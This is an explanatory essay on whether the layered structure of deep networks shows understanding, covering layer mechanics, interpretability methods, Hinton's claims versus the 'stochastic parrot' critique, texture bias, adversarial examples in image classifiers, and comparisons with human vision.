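# Does the layered structure of deep networks show understanding, and what evidence would settle it?

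## What does it mean to say that a layered network understands something?

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through a series of simple numerical steps called layers. The network's depth is the number of layers the input passes through in sequence. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers over many examples until its outputs are mostly right, so nobody writes the rules for recognising a bird or continuing a sentence. Researchers often find that early layers of the resulting network respond to simple patterns and later layers to more abstract properties. Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, hold that networks of this kind understand what they process. Others hold that they match patterns in very elaborate ways without understanding anything. The dispute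 is partly about what happens in the layers and partly about what "understand" means, and these two questions are easy to confuse.

### How a layer works

The numbers that a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the standard recipe for computing them, which comes to this:

x_j = σ(W_j x_{j−1} + b_j)

Here x_{j−1} is the list of activations from the previous layer or, for the first layer, the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. W_j is a grid of numbers called weights, which set how much each incoming number raises or lowers each of the layer's totals. The numbers in b_j, called biases, shift those totals up or down. σ is a nonlinearity, most commonly the rectified linear unit or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

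In a StarTalk interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Hinton builds one unit of such a layer by hand. The unit takes input from two neighbouring columns of three pixels each. It has a weight of +1 for each pixel on the left, a weight of −1 for each pixel on the right, and a bias of −0.5. The arrangement is Hinton's, but the numbers here are only for illustration. If the left pixels have brightness 0.9 and the right ones 0.2, the weighted sum is 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1, the bias lowers it to 1.6, and the ReLU outputs 1.6. If all six pixels have brightness 0.9, the weighted sum is zero, the bias makes it negative, and the ReLU outputs zero. The unit therefore detects an edge that is brighter on the left than on the right.

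Each layer of a deep network can detect combinations of the features detected by the layer below. In Hinton's design, one unit in the second layer responds when several edges line up and meet in a point, which might be a beak or an arrowhead. Another responds to a rough circle of edges, which might be an eye or a button. A unit in the third layer responds when a possible eye and a possible beak are in the right spatial relation for a bird's head, and the output unit for "bird" adds up the evidence from heads, feet and wing tips. This is a sketch of how a person might design a network, so it doesn't establish what trained networks contain. Hinton allows that there may be much better intermediate features than beaks.

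Without the nonlinearity, stacking layers would add nothing, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ multiplies out to a single layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. Freeborn explains that a network with ReLUs divides the input space into flat-sided regions and applies one linear formula inside each. He trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 24 units, on 262,144 points describing a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater. The network reproduced the landscape as flat facets joined at their edges. He says neural networks are literally sophisticated curve fitters. Both sides can accept that description and still disagree over whether fitting a curve to a subject can ever amount to understanding it.

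Nobody could set a billion weights by hand, so a program adjusts them through training, starting from random values. It feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the gap as a single number, the loss L. It then changes every weight w to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size and the derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss would rise if w rose. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one backward pass through the layers, which is far faster than nudging each weight in turn and watching the output. People write this rule for changing the weights, but training produces the weights themselves, which Hinton describes as "a trillion real numbers and nobody quite knows how they work". Researchers then try the network on test data, examples that played no part in training, to see whether it has picked up regularities or only stored the training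 examples.

### Image networks and transformers

Much of the evidence about layers comes from two designs. One is the convolutional network, the classic design for images, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, so one edge detector serves the whole image. In its basic form, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses the philosophy of understanding to interpret research on the inner workings of language models. It treats convolutional networks as the paradigm of a cascade, in which lines and edges combine into patterns and patterns into objects.

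The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Where a basic convolutional layer passes on F(h), the result of its computation on the incoming numbers h, a transformer layer passes on h + F(h). (Many later image networks also add in this way.)

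Transformers alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer computes a "query" for each token and a "key" for each token before it. The better a key matches the query, the more of that earlier token's information the layer adds to the current token's stream. Keller and Eisenmann's example is the word "bat", whose vector may at first carry features of both sports and animals but may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work within the stream of a single token. They combine existing features and add associated information, so "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together can bring in information about the landmark and its city. At the end, the network turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, and in basic training it learns to predict that token over vast amounts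 of text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, and work through a problem in words before answering.

In a basic cascade, a later layer can use only what the layer just below supplies. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a shared stream, so information can travel past a layer unchanged, and a later layer may draw on something that was in the stream from the start. The order of the layers alone therefore doesn't show that each one builds on the last.

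### The vocabulary of looking inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine and change a trained network's internal states to learn how it computes its outputs. Their basic term is "feature", which means a property of the input that a network encodes, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. If a layer has a thousand activations, its state for a given input is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the distance of that point along the direction for furriness measures how strongly the network represents the input as furry. A layer can hold more features than it has units because a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions almost at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. Any one unit then takes part in many features, so inspecting units one by one reveals little.

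A sparse autoencoder is a second network that undoes the mixture by splitting a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it to reproduce the activations from a much longer list of numbers that it computes, and penalise it unless nearly all of those numbers are close to zero. Beckmann and Queloz note that specialists still debate whether these features are the ones the network itself uses.

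A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test that with an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's activations made to see whether its output changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case from the AI company Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in pictures. When they fixed that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge. A circuit is a set of connected features and weights that together carry out an identifiable computation.

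### Hinton's claim and the stochastic parrot

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and was among those who introduced backpropagation. In a telephone interview just after the announcement, he said he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he says "these things really do understand what they're saying" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*).

Hinton's argument is clearest in the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page. It starts from a tiny 1985 language model that combined two rival theories of meaning. One theory holds that a word's meaning is a pattern of active features, and the other that it lies in how the word relates to other words in sentences. From its errors in predicting the next word, the model learned to turn words into features and to make those features interact to predict the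 features of the next word. It stored no sentences, yet it could complete new ones. Hinton regards today's large language models as its descendants and as the best model of how people understand language, and he concludes that they "understand language in much the same way as we do". TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a secondhand summary of his views, reports that he identifies understanding with the structure that forms when the words of a sentence fit together.

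Hinton's argument has two premises, that a network's knowledge sits in interacting features rather than in stored text, and that human knowledge of language does too. He overstates the first when he tells StarTalk that a network "won't literally remember the data at all". Beckmann and Queloz cite several studies in which language models memorised fragments of their training text word for word. It is much safer to claim that networks do a good deal besides remembering. The second premise concerns the brain, and Hinton says in the same interview that nobody knows how the brain gets the information it needs to adjust its connections, and that it may well not use backpropagation. The likeness he has in mind must therefore lie in how networks and brains represent language, rather than in how they learn it.

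The best-known denial is named after a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues, which called large language models "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by probability). Freeborn summarises the charge as one of mimicking competence without grasping meaning. Bender and Alexander Koller had already argued in 2020 against the claim that such models understand language. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues from psychology, philosophy and computer science, gives one of their reasons, which is that language models lack the communicative intentions needed to connect words with the world in the right way. According to Hinton, another group of opponents, the linguists of Noam Chomsky's school, think it is nonsense to say that these systems understand, because the systems do not process language as people do.

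Beckmann and Queloz describe a more mechanical version of the denial, in which a language model is a scaled-up n-gram model. An n-gram model counts how often short sequences of words occur and uses those counts to predict "dog" or "cat" after "The best pet is a". Discoveries about layers can refute this version. If a model's predictions depend on a feature that unifies hundreds of different descriptions of one bridge, then word counts don't fully explain those predictions. Such discoveries can't refute the version about intentions unless someone first shows that an intention is the kind of thing that activations could contain. Whether interpretability has refuted the stochastic parrot therefore depends on which version is meant.

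One argument against understanding in deep networks is that predicting the next token is such a simple task that memorised patterns explain the behaviour better than cognition does. Keller and Eisenmann think this rests on misconceptions about optimisation, and Beckmann and Queloz make the related point that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. Their reply seems right, because the objective determines which outputs score well but not what computation produces them. For the same reason, though, the objective cannot show that the computation is anything better than counting, so both sides have to examine the computation itself.

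People debating whether networks understand also have to agree on what to look for. When Hinton defended his view at the University of Toronto in October 2023, a computer science student, Shalev Lifshitz, debated the point with him and remained undecided. Lifshitz told the University of Toronto (2023) that the answer depends on the definition of "understanding".

### Two accounts of understanding

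Chen and colleagues treat understanding as a relation between a system and a target, and sort the possible definitions by what makes the relation hold. On a model-based account, it holds because of the system's internal representations or algorithms. On an ability-based account, it holds because of what the system can do, such as answer questions about how things would have gone had some detail been different. Either account can add requirements about causal history or experience. The system's states may have to come from contact with the target, directly or through the people who wrote or labelled its training data. The system may also need to have had the relevant experience, in the sense that a mother might tell her thirteen-year-old daughter, who knows the word "love", that she does not yet know what love is.

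Their worked example has two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a lookup table of times and distances observed in real falls. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. It gives 4.9 metres for one second and 19.6 metres for two. On an imagined test, LOOK-UP is right on 83% of the inputs and EQUATION on 76%. LOOK-UP does better because its observations include the effect of air friction, which the formula leaves out.

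Someone who holds that the test score constitutes understanding must say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better than EQUATION does. A defender of the model-based account will say that EQUATION understands them better, because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time and LOOK-UP's table does not. On this account, the scores are only evidence of understanding, and in this case they are misleading evidence. Chen and colleagues present the disagreement through two characters, Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode, who have the same facts.

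Ability-based accounts do not necessarily favour the table. Most people who test AI systems care about performance on new cases, and LOOK-UP cannot give an answer for a time that is missing from its list. If generalisation counts as part of the ability, EQUATION understands on both accounts, but for different reasons. One account identifies its understanding with the formula inside it, and the other with the performance that the formula causes.

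The extra requirements are less decisive. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has an excellent causal history, though it would understand only something narrow, such as falls of these durations under these conditions, and hardly gravity. The example doesn't specify EQUATION's history, so people who disagree about the pair may be assuming different histories. Requiring experience doesn't readily settle whether either of two bare calculating systems understands. That requirement is more compelling in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book, and in Ned Block's related case of a machine that seems intelligent but works entirely from stored tables.

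LOOK-UP and EQUATION are both quite unlike a trained network, but LOOK-UP comes closer if it draws a straight line between neighbouring entries. Suppose the entries come from falls without friction: 19.6 metres at two seconds and 44.1 at three. For 2.5 seconds the table now gives 31.85 metres and the formula gives 30.63, an error of 4%. Entries every half second would cut the largest error between entries to a quarter of its size, and with enough entries no practical test within the table's range could distinguish the two systems. They still differ outside that range. If whole-second entries stop at five seconds and the table extends its last straight line, it gives about 343 metres for a ten-second fall, while the formula gives 490. On Freeborn's description, a ReLU network also joins straight pieces, but in vastly more dimensions, and training determines where they join. Correct answers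 to new questions of a familiar sort are therefore rather weak evidence that a network has found the rule. The ability theorist must say how far the ability has to extend, and the model theorist must say whether a fine enough patchwork of straight pieces counts as representing the law.

Each account also has a persistent problem. A system may contain a representation without using it. Few would credit a student with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplied it, even if a scan showed that her brain encoded it. The problem for the behavioural account is that an observer sees only a finite number of performances and must decide which general ability they show. EQUATION's success in a vacuum could show some understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues observe that this gap is one reason people who start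 from behaviour end up looking inside the system.

### Concepts, states of the world, principles

Beckmann and Queloz propose a largely model-based account of understanding in language models. They assume that understanding consists of grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it by what the system connects and what kind of internal structure makes the connections.

On this account, conceptual understanding requires features. A model has something like a concept of the Golden Gate Bridge when one internal direction responds to the bridge's many names, descriptions and images. A feature for famous landmarks would also respond to these, so the feature must reach its strongest activation only for this bridge. It must also play a causal role in the model's output, which is why the intervention on Claude matters to the argument. This causal condition addresses the worry about idle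 representations and brings the account somewhat closer to ability-based views of understanding.

State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features that match contingent facts about the world. In the simplest picture, weights in an MLP layer connect the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to features for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937", so activating the first feature activates the others. Some of this knowledge is static, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, but some has to change with the situation. A much-discussed candidate for this changing knowledge is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves and whose activations reveal the position on the board.

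Principled understanding, the highest tier, requires a compact circuit that connects many facts by a rule, so that the model no longer relies on memorising each one. Beckmann and Queloz see grokking, a sudden switch from memorising the training examples to handling new ones, as an early sign that training can produce such a circuit.

For falling objects, a model at the first tier would have a single feature that brings together "drops", "plummets" and a picture of an apple leaving its branch. At the second tier, it would connect a fall of two seconds with 19.6 metres, and at the third, it would have a circuit that computes half of gt² for any t. On this view, stored facts count as understanding only when they connect concepts. LOOK-UP has many correct facts but doesn't reach even the first tier, because it pairs numbers with numbers and contains nothing that represents falling.

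Beckmann and Queloz think a model can occupy more than one tier. Memorised phrases, crude rules of thumb and genuine circuits can all operate in the same network, sometimes in parallel, and they regard this mixture as a real difference from human thinking. They say one should ask which kind of mechanism handles a given task within a given model.

### Which system, which subject, how much

That is one reason why the bare question "Do networks understand?" has no answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish several things S could be: a whole class, such as transformer-based language models; a particular trained model with its weights frozen; that model with access to outside resources, such as the internet or a person who prompts it through a problem step by step; or the model and the person together. A solution reached through such prompting may be good evidence about the pair but poor evidence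 about the model alone. Commercial products make S even harder to identify, since a single product may route different questions to different models.

A claim that a network understands something should also specify what it understands. "Language" could mean the meanings of words or the syntax of English, and a system might do well on one and badly on the other. Freeborn thinks the debate has confused two questions: whether language models acquire an understanding of human language, and whether that gives them an understanding of the world that language describes. These questions call for different evidence. For example, a feature that tracks grammatical number is relevant to the first but provides almost no evidence about the second.

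Even with S and T fixed, understanding can come in degrees. On Freeborn's account, a system understands to the degree that its internal model captures real regularities in compact form and supports successful predictions across a wide range of conditions. A system that has only memorised its data has no understanding, and most real systems fall somewhere between that and full understanding. Chen and colleagues show that what counts as deeper understanding also depends on the account. On a model-based view, a system that contains Newton's laws of motion understands the planets more deeply than one that contains only Kepler's laws, because Kepler's follow from Newton's. On an ability-based view, a system understands more deeply if it performs better or more broadly, including in conditions unlike those of training. If causal history matters, a system that has received both pictures of strawberries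 and text about them understands strawberries more deeply than one that has received only text. If experience matters, a person who has tasted a strawberry also understands them more deeply than the text-only system.

If understanding comes in degrees, two reactions that Freeborn describes also become less compelling. People ask how a network could solve a hard problem without understanding, and then how it could fail at an easy one if it understood anything. A system that grasps part of a subject, by means that work in some conditions and fail in others, would prompt both reactions.

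## What do the layers of an image network learn?

Hinton designed his bird detector by hand, so he knew what each layer did. In a trained network, researchers could at first easily inspect only the first layer, whose weights act directly on pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. The weights of a higher layer act on other features, so a person learns almost nothing from seeing them displayed. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to see what the higher layers respond to.

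### From edges to objects

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, each with one of a thousand labels. For a given feature, they found the nine photographs that activated it most. They then set every other activation in that layer to zero and ran the remaining signal backwards through the network to the pixels. The result looks like a faint piece of the original photograph and shows which parts of the photograph caused the activation. Max pooling, a common step in these networks, can't be run backwards directly because it keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so they recorded where each of those activations had been.

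The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and the third to textures such as mesh, and to printed text. Features in the fourth layer were more specific to particular categories, including dogs' faces and birds' legs, and some in the fifth responded to entire objects, such as keyboards, or dogs in various poses. The lower layers settled after a few passes through the training photographs, while the upper ones took 40 to 50.

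Such features are easy to misname. The photographs that most activated one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the backward pass showed that the feature was responding to grass in the background. Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square over photographs and tracked how the output changed. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball", because the dog had a ball. In a picture of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the network's classification depended most on the wheel.

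Zeiler and Fergus then tested whether the network treats the same part of different dogs alike. They hid one part, such as the left eye, in five photographs and measured how much the resulting changes in activations differed between dogs. In the fifth layer, the measure was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses and 0.107 for randomly chosen patches, so the network did treat corresponding parts alike to some extent, though five photographs are very few. By the seventh layer, the gap between these parts and random patches had almost vanished. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds instead.

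Four years later, David Bau and colleagues replaced inspection by eye with a measurement in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled pictures in which people had outlined about 1,200 colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then compared those regions A with the outlines B of each concept, using the ratio of the shared area to the combined area:

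IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04. Colours and textures dominated the early layers, and detectors for objects and parts became more common later, which confirms the general order that Zeiler and Fergus saw. The threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. A unit can therefore qualify as a dog detector while also responding to many things other than dogs.

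### How one network builds a car detector

These methods show what a unit responds to, but not how the network computes the response. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues, addresses that question by tracing individual circuits through InceptionV1, a Google image network also known as GoogLeNet. A unit in one of its middle layers responds to cars. Units in the layer below respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and each connects to the car unit through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position.

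The arrangement of the weights is easy to read. Window activations raise the car unit's total when they occur near the top of the grid and lower it near the bottom. Wheels do the reverse. Car bodies raise the total, especially towards the bottom. Written out, the computation is the layer formula from before, applied to three inputs:

a_car = ReLU( Σ_p [ w_window(p) a_window(p) + w_body(p) a_body(p) + w_wheel(p) a_wheel(p) ] + b )

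where p runs over the 25 positions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that windows at the top add 2, the body adds 1.5, wheels at the bottom add 2 and the bias subtracts 3. The total is 2.5 and the unit responds. If the car is upside down, the windows and wheels each subtract 2, the total is −5.5 and the ReLU outputs zero. A unit of this kind goes some way towards explaining why Zeiler and Fergus found that their network's output survived changes of position and size but generally not rotation.

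The car circuit is the best evidence in this section for the optimistic reading of layers. It requires the windows to be above the wheels, whereas a detector that only checked for parts would also respond to a heap of windows and wheels. The circuit therefore encodes something true about cars, in weights that nobody wrote by hand. But it is a single, unusually tidy case. Olah and colleagues report that the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs, instead of refining the car detector further. This is an example of superposition.

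### Abstraction without magic

Empiricists such as John Locke and David Hume could have used such a mechanism. They held that general ideas come from experience, but experience supplies only particular things. Locke thought that the mind forms an idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral nor scalene. George Berkeley objected that nobody can picture such a triangle. Hume proposed that one particular triangle stands in for the others, which the mind recalls as needed, but he could attribute this recall only to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

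In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that convolutional networks show how general ideas can be formed from particular examples, through a process he calls transformational abstraction. Two photographs of a chair may have hardly any pixel values in common, because the chair's position, size and angle all affect the pixels. Buckner proposes that convolution and pooling gradually remove the effects of this irrelevant variation. Convolution detects a pattern wherever it occurs, and pooling then discards some of the information about its position. If an edge detector gives 0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0 at four neighbouring positions, max pooling passes on 1.6, and it still passes on 1.6 if the edge moves to one of the other three. After many rounds, photographs of chairs lie close together in the space of activations, and a simple boundary can separate them from photographs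 of tables. On this account, the general idea of a chair is a region in that space and each photograph of a chair is a point in it, so nobody has to imagine a chair without a definite shape.

This is an advance on Hume, because every step is a calculation. But tolerance of changes in position and pose falls short of having a concept. Tolerance of position is partly built into a convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, so it is little evidence of what the network has learned. Tolerance of pose is more impressive, because no simple shift turns a side view of a dog into a front view. But tolerance only ensures that a feature keeps responding to different views of a thing. A concept of a dog must also exclude things that resemble dogs only in some respect, and a fur detector would be more tolerant than a dog detector, since fur looks much the same in any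 pose. Buckner's argument concerns perceptual abstraction, and he can accept that people do more with concepts than sort pictures. The question for image networks is whether the features that remain after repeated pooling represent the dog's shape or only its fur.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether 97 people and four convolutional networks classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the local patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then chose among 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right answer and did not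 mention shape or texture. All four networks had correctly classified the original object and texture pictures, so a network's choice could not be due to failing to recognise one of the two.

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. GoogLeNet is the design in which Olah and colleagues found the car circuit. A network can evidently contain a circuit that checks how an object's parts are arranged and still classify mostly by texture when shape and texture conflict.

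Texture works as a guide because ImageNet rarely punishes reliance on it. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier work by Gatys and colleagues on a summary of a network's activations that records how strongly pairs of features occur together and ignores where:

G_ij = Σ_p a_i(p) a_j(p)

A simple classifier that received only these numbers did almost as well as the full network. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNets, which examine small patches of a picture separately and add up the evidence for each category. Shuffling the patches would not change the answer, because addition ignores order. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, it rose to 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore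 poor evidence that a network recognises objects by their shape. This is an example of the wider problem of shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer in the training data without being what makes it right.

A network of stacked convolutional layers need not have this bias. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. It classified by shape in 81% of its decisions and handled almost every kind of distortion they tested better than the standard network did, except blurring. The 9-pixel BagNet scored only 10.0% on the repainted images, which confirms that local patches were no longer enough.

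In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that the way developers crop and alter the training pictures affects texture bias much more than the network's design does. Aggressive random cropping, which often leaves only a piece of the object, increases reliance on texture. A probe could also read an object's shape from the inner layers of networks that classified by texture, so at least some of the bias comes from which information the final layers use.

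### Adversarial examples

Reliance on texture is at least intelligible to people, who can see an elephant's skin as well as a network can. Adversarial examples are stranger. These are inputs that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gives a wrong answer. The recipe reuses backpropagation, this time to find how the loss changes with each pixel rather than with each weight:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

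In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel value in a photograph by the same small amount, in whichever direction raised the network's loss. The network had classified the original as a panda, but it classified the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A person sees no difference between the two. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the error to many tiny changes adding up. A 224-by-224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers. If the weights on them have an average size of 0.01, moving each number by 0.007 in the worst direction shifts a weighted sum by about 10.5, which can easily outweigh the original evidence.

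In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues offer an alternative to the natural conclusion that the network's apparent grasp of pandas was an illusion. For a problem with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, let f(x) be a measurable property of the picture x. The property is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst permitted change to each picture. Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary photographs contain many properties that are useful but not robust, and that networks learn them because training rewards anything that predicts the label.

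In their main experiment, they took small photographs in ten categories, picked a new label for each at random, and altered the photograph imperceptibly until a standard network gave it that label. To a person, the training set looks full of mistakes, with obvious dogs labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was correct on about 63% of them, where guessing would give 10%. The invisible alterations must have carried information about what cats look like, since nothing else in the training set did.

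How much this helps the case for understanding depends on the account. An ability theorist can say that the network has a real and general skill, because the patterns it uses hold across new photographs. But the skill fails under changes to the image that leave the animal as it was, and a useful concept of a cat should survive those changes. On a model-based account, the network has found a regularity in photographs of cats rather than in cats themselves. Buckner (2020) compares the invisible patterns to artefacts in science, which arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Scientists can learn from an artefact once they know how it arises, but until then it may mislead them. I think this caution is right, because nobody has shown in general which of these patterns would remain useful with a different camera or a different set of pictures.

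### Do larger networks see shapes?

These results all come from older networks, and newer ones choose shape much more often. The vision transformer, a common newer design, cuts a picture into patches and treats them as tokens, so attention can relate distant parts of the picture from the first layers. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a vision transformer that chose shape in 87% of its decisions on images like those Geirhos and colleagues made.

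*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that the shape score is relative, so it rises when a network gets either better at shape or worse at texture. Suppose a network names the shape in 20% of trials and the texture in 60%. Its shape score is 20/(20 + 60), or 25%. If a change in training cuts its texture answers to 5% and leaves its shape answers the same, the score rises to 20/(20 + 5), or 80%, though the network recognises no more shapes than before.

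Visual anagrams avoid this problem. Each one consists of 16 square patches that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Because the two pictures contain identical patches, a network that only adds up local evidence cannot tell them apart, and a BagNet scored at chance. The best of the 86 models in the study were large transformers trained without labels or on pictures paired with text. Blocking attention between distant patches made them fail, and their activations shifted from local to global information around the middle layers. In these models, later layers therefore add information about the whole shape that the early layers lack.

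Depth can matter in convolutional networks too. Doshi (2025) studied contour integration, the grouping of separate but aligned edges into one long curve, which people do effortlessly. According to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, a modified AlexNet achieved human-like performance after the researchers changed the training data and let each successive layer cover a larger part of the picture.

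People are still clearly better than networks at recognizing objects by shape alone. Biyu He of New York University and her colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks in a study in *iScience*. Deutschlandfunk's *Menschen sind noch deutlich besser in Bilderkennung als KI-Programme* (2026) describes the 240 test images, which included black silhouettes, patches of fur without an outline, and rows of small objects that kept the inner details but destroyed the overall form. No network matched the human pattern of success across all the conditions. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reports that the networks did consistently worse than people whenever recognition depended only on overall shape.

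In a follow-up, the team filled the outlines of cats and butterflies with small crosses. People still named the animals, while most networks gave labels such as "crossword puzzle", "window screen" or "chain mail". These ImageNet categories describe the filling rather well, so the networks had detected a real feature of the picture but gave the outline too little weight. Silhouettes and crosses also differ greatly from training photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues had already warned that this unfamiliarity alone can hurt a network's performance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of a gap in what networks can do with shape than of its cause.

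### Are image networks models of human sight?

If layers trained only to label photographs ended up computing what the brain computes, anyone who credits people with visual understanding would have a strong reason to credit the network with some of it. But a network wouldn't have to resemble human vision to understand something about objects, since it could recognise them in its own way.

The case that image networks resemble human vision rests on their accuracy, on errors similar to human ones, and above all on brain recordings. Researchers show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, then test how well the network's activations predict the brain's. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, object that such tests rarely show why a prediction succeeds. Photographs of faces share colours and textures as well as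 a shape, so a network that responds only to skin could predict the activity of neurons that respond to the shape of a face. Brain-Score, a widely used set of such tests, adds to the problem by averaging over conditions that the original experiments kept separate, such as photographs and line drawings. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments that change one property at a time, and say that by this standard networks "account for almost no findings" from the psychology of vision.

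The journal printed replies alongside the article. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about the brain, so the failure of one trained network counts only against that network. James DiCarlo and colleagues replied that a theory of vision must work on actual images, which most psychological models cannot do, and that psychological findings should join the existing tests. Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *For deep networks, the whole equals the sum of the parts*, sided largely with the critics. They hold that convolutional networks are more sensitive than people to local detail but do not encode abstract relations, and they recommend adding machinery that does. The defenders are right that one network's failure does not rule out all the others, but by the same reasoning one network's success is equally weak evidence about networks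 in general.

Later experiments have supported the complaint about confounded predictions. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people as they viewed photographs, cut-out objects, and scrambled versions that kept the texture but no recognisable object. The networks' activations for the original photographs predicted people's responses to those photographs only marginally better than activations for the scrambled versions did. This held for five network designs, including a transformer. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) presents a similar thesis, starting from the observation that making networks more accurate does not reliably improve their predictions of brain activity. *Scene segmentation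 processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* reports that early layers predict scalp recordings better than the deep layers that specialise in object categories, and attributes the match to the separation of a scene into regions. However, scalp recordings are coarse, and people in Loke and colleagues' experiment saw each image for only a tenth of a second, so slower processing of shape could have gone undetected.

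Texture-like activity also appears in brains. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from a late stage of the monkey visual system while researchers independently varied shape, texture and pose. If that stage favours texture while people overwhelmingly report shape, the brain must extract shape in some further step. Hermann and her colleagues found that shape is readable inside texture-biased networks, so brains and networks may differ less in what their intermediate stages contain than in how they use it.

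Even the resemblance in texture is imperfect. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) found no connection between a convolutional network's score as a model of the brain and how closely its representation of textures matches human perception. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) found that vision transformers predict human texture recognition better than a convolutional network does.

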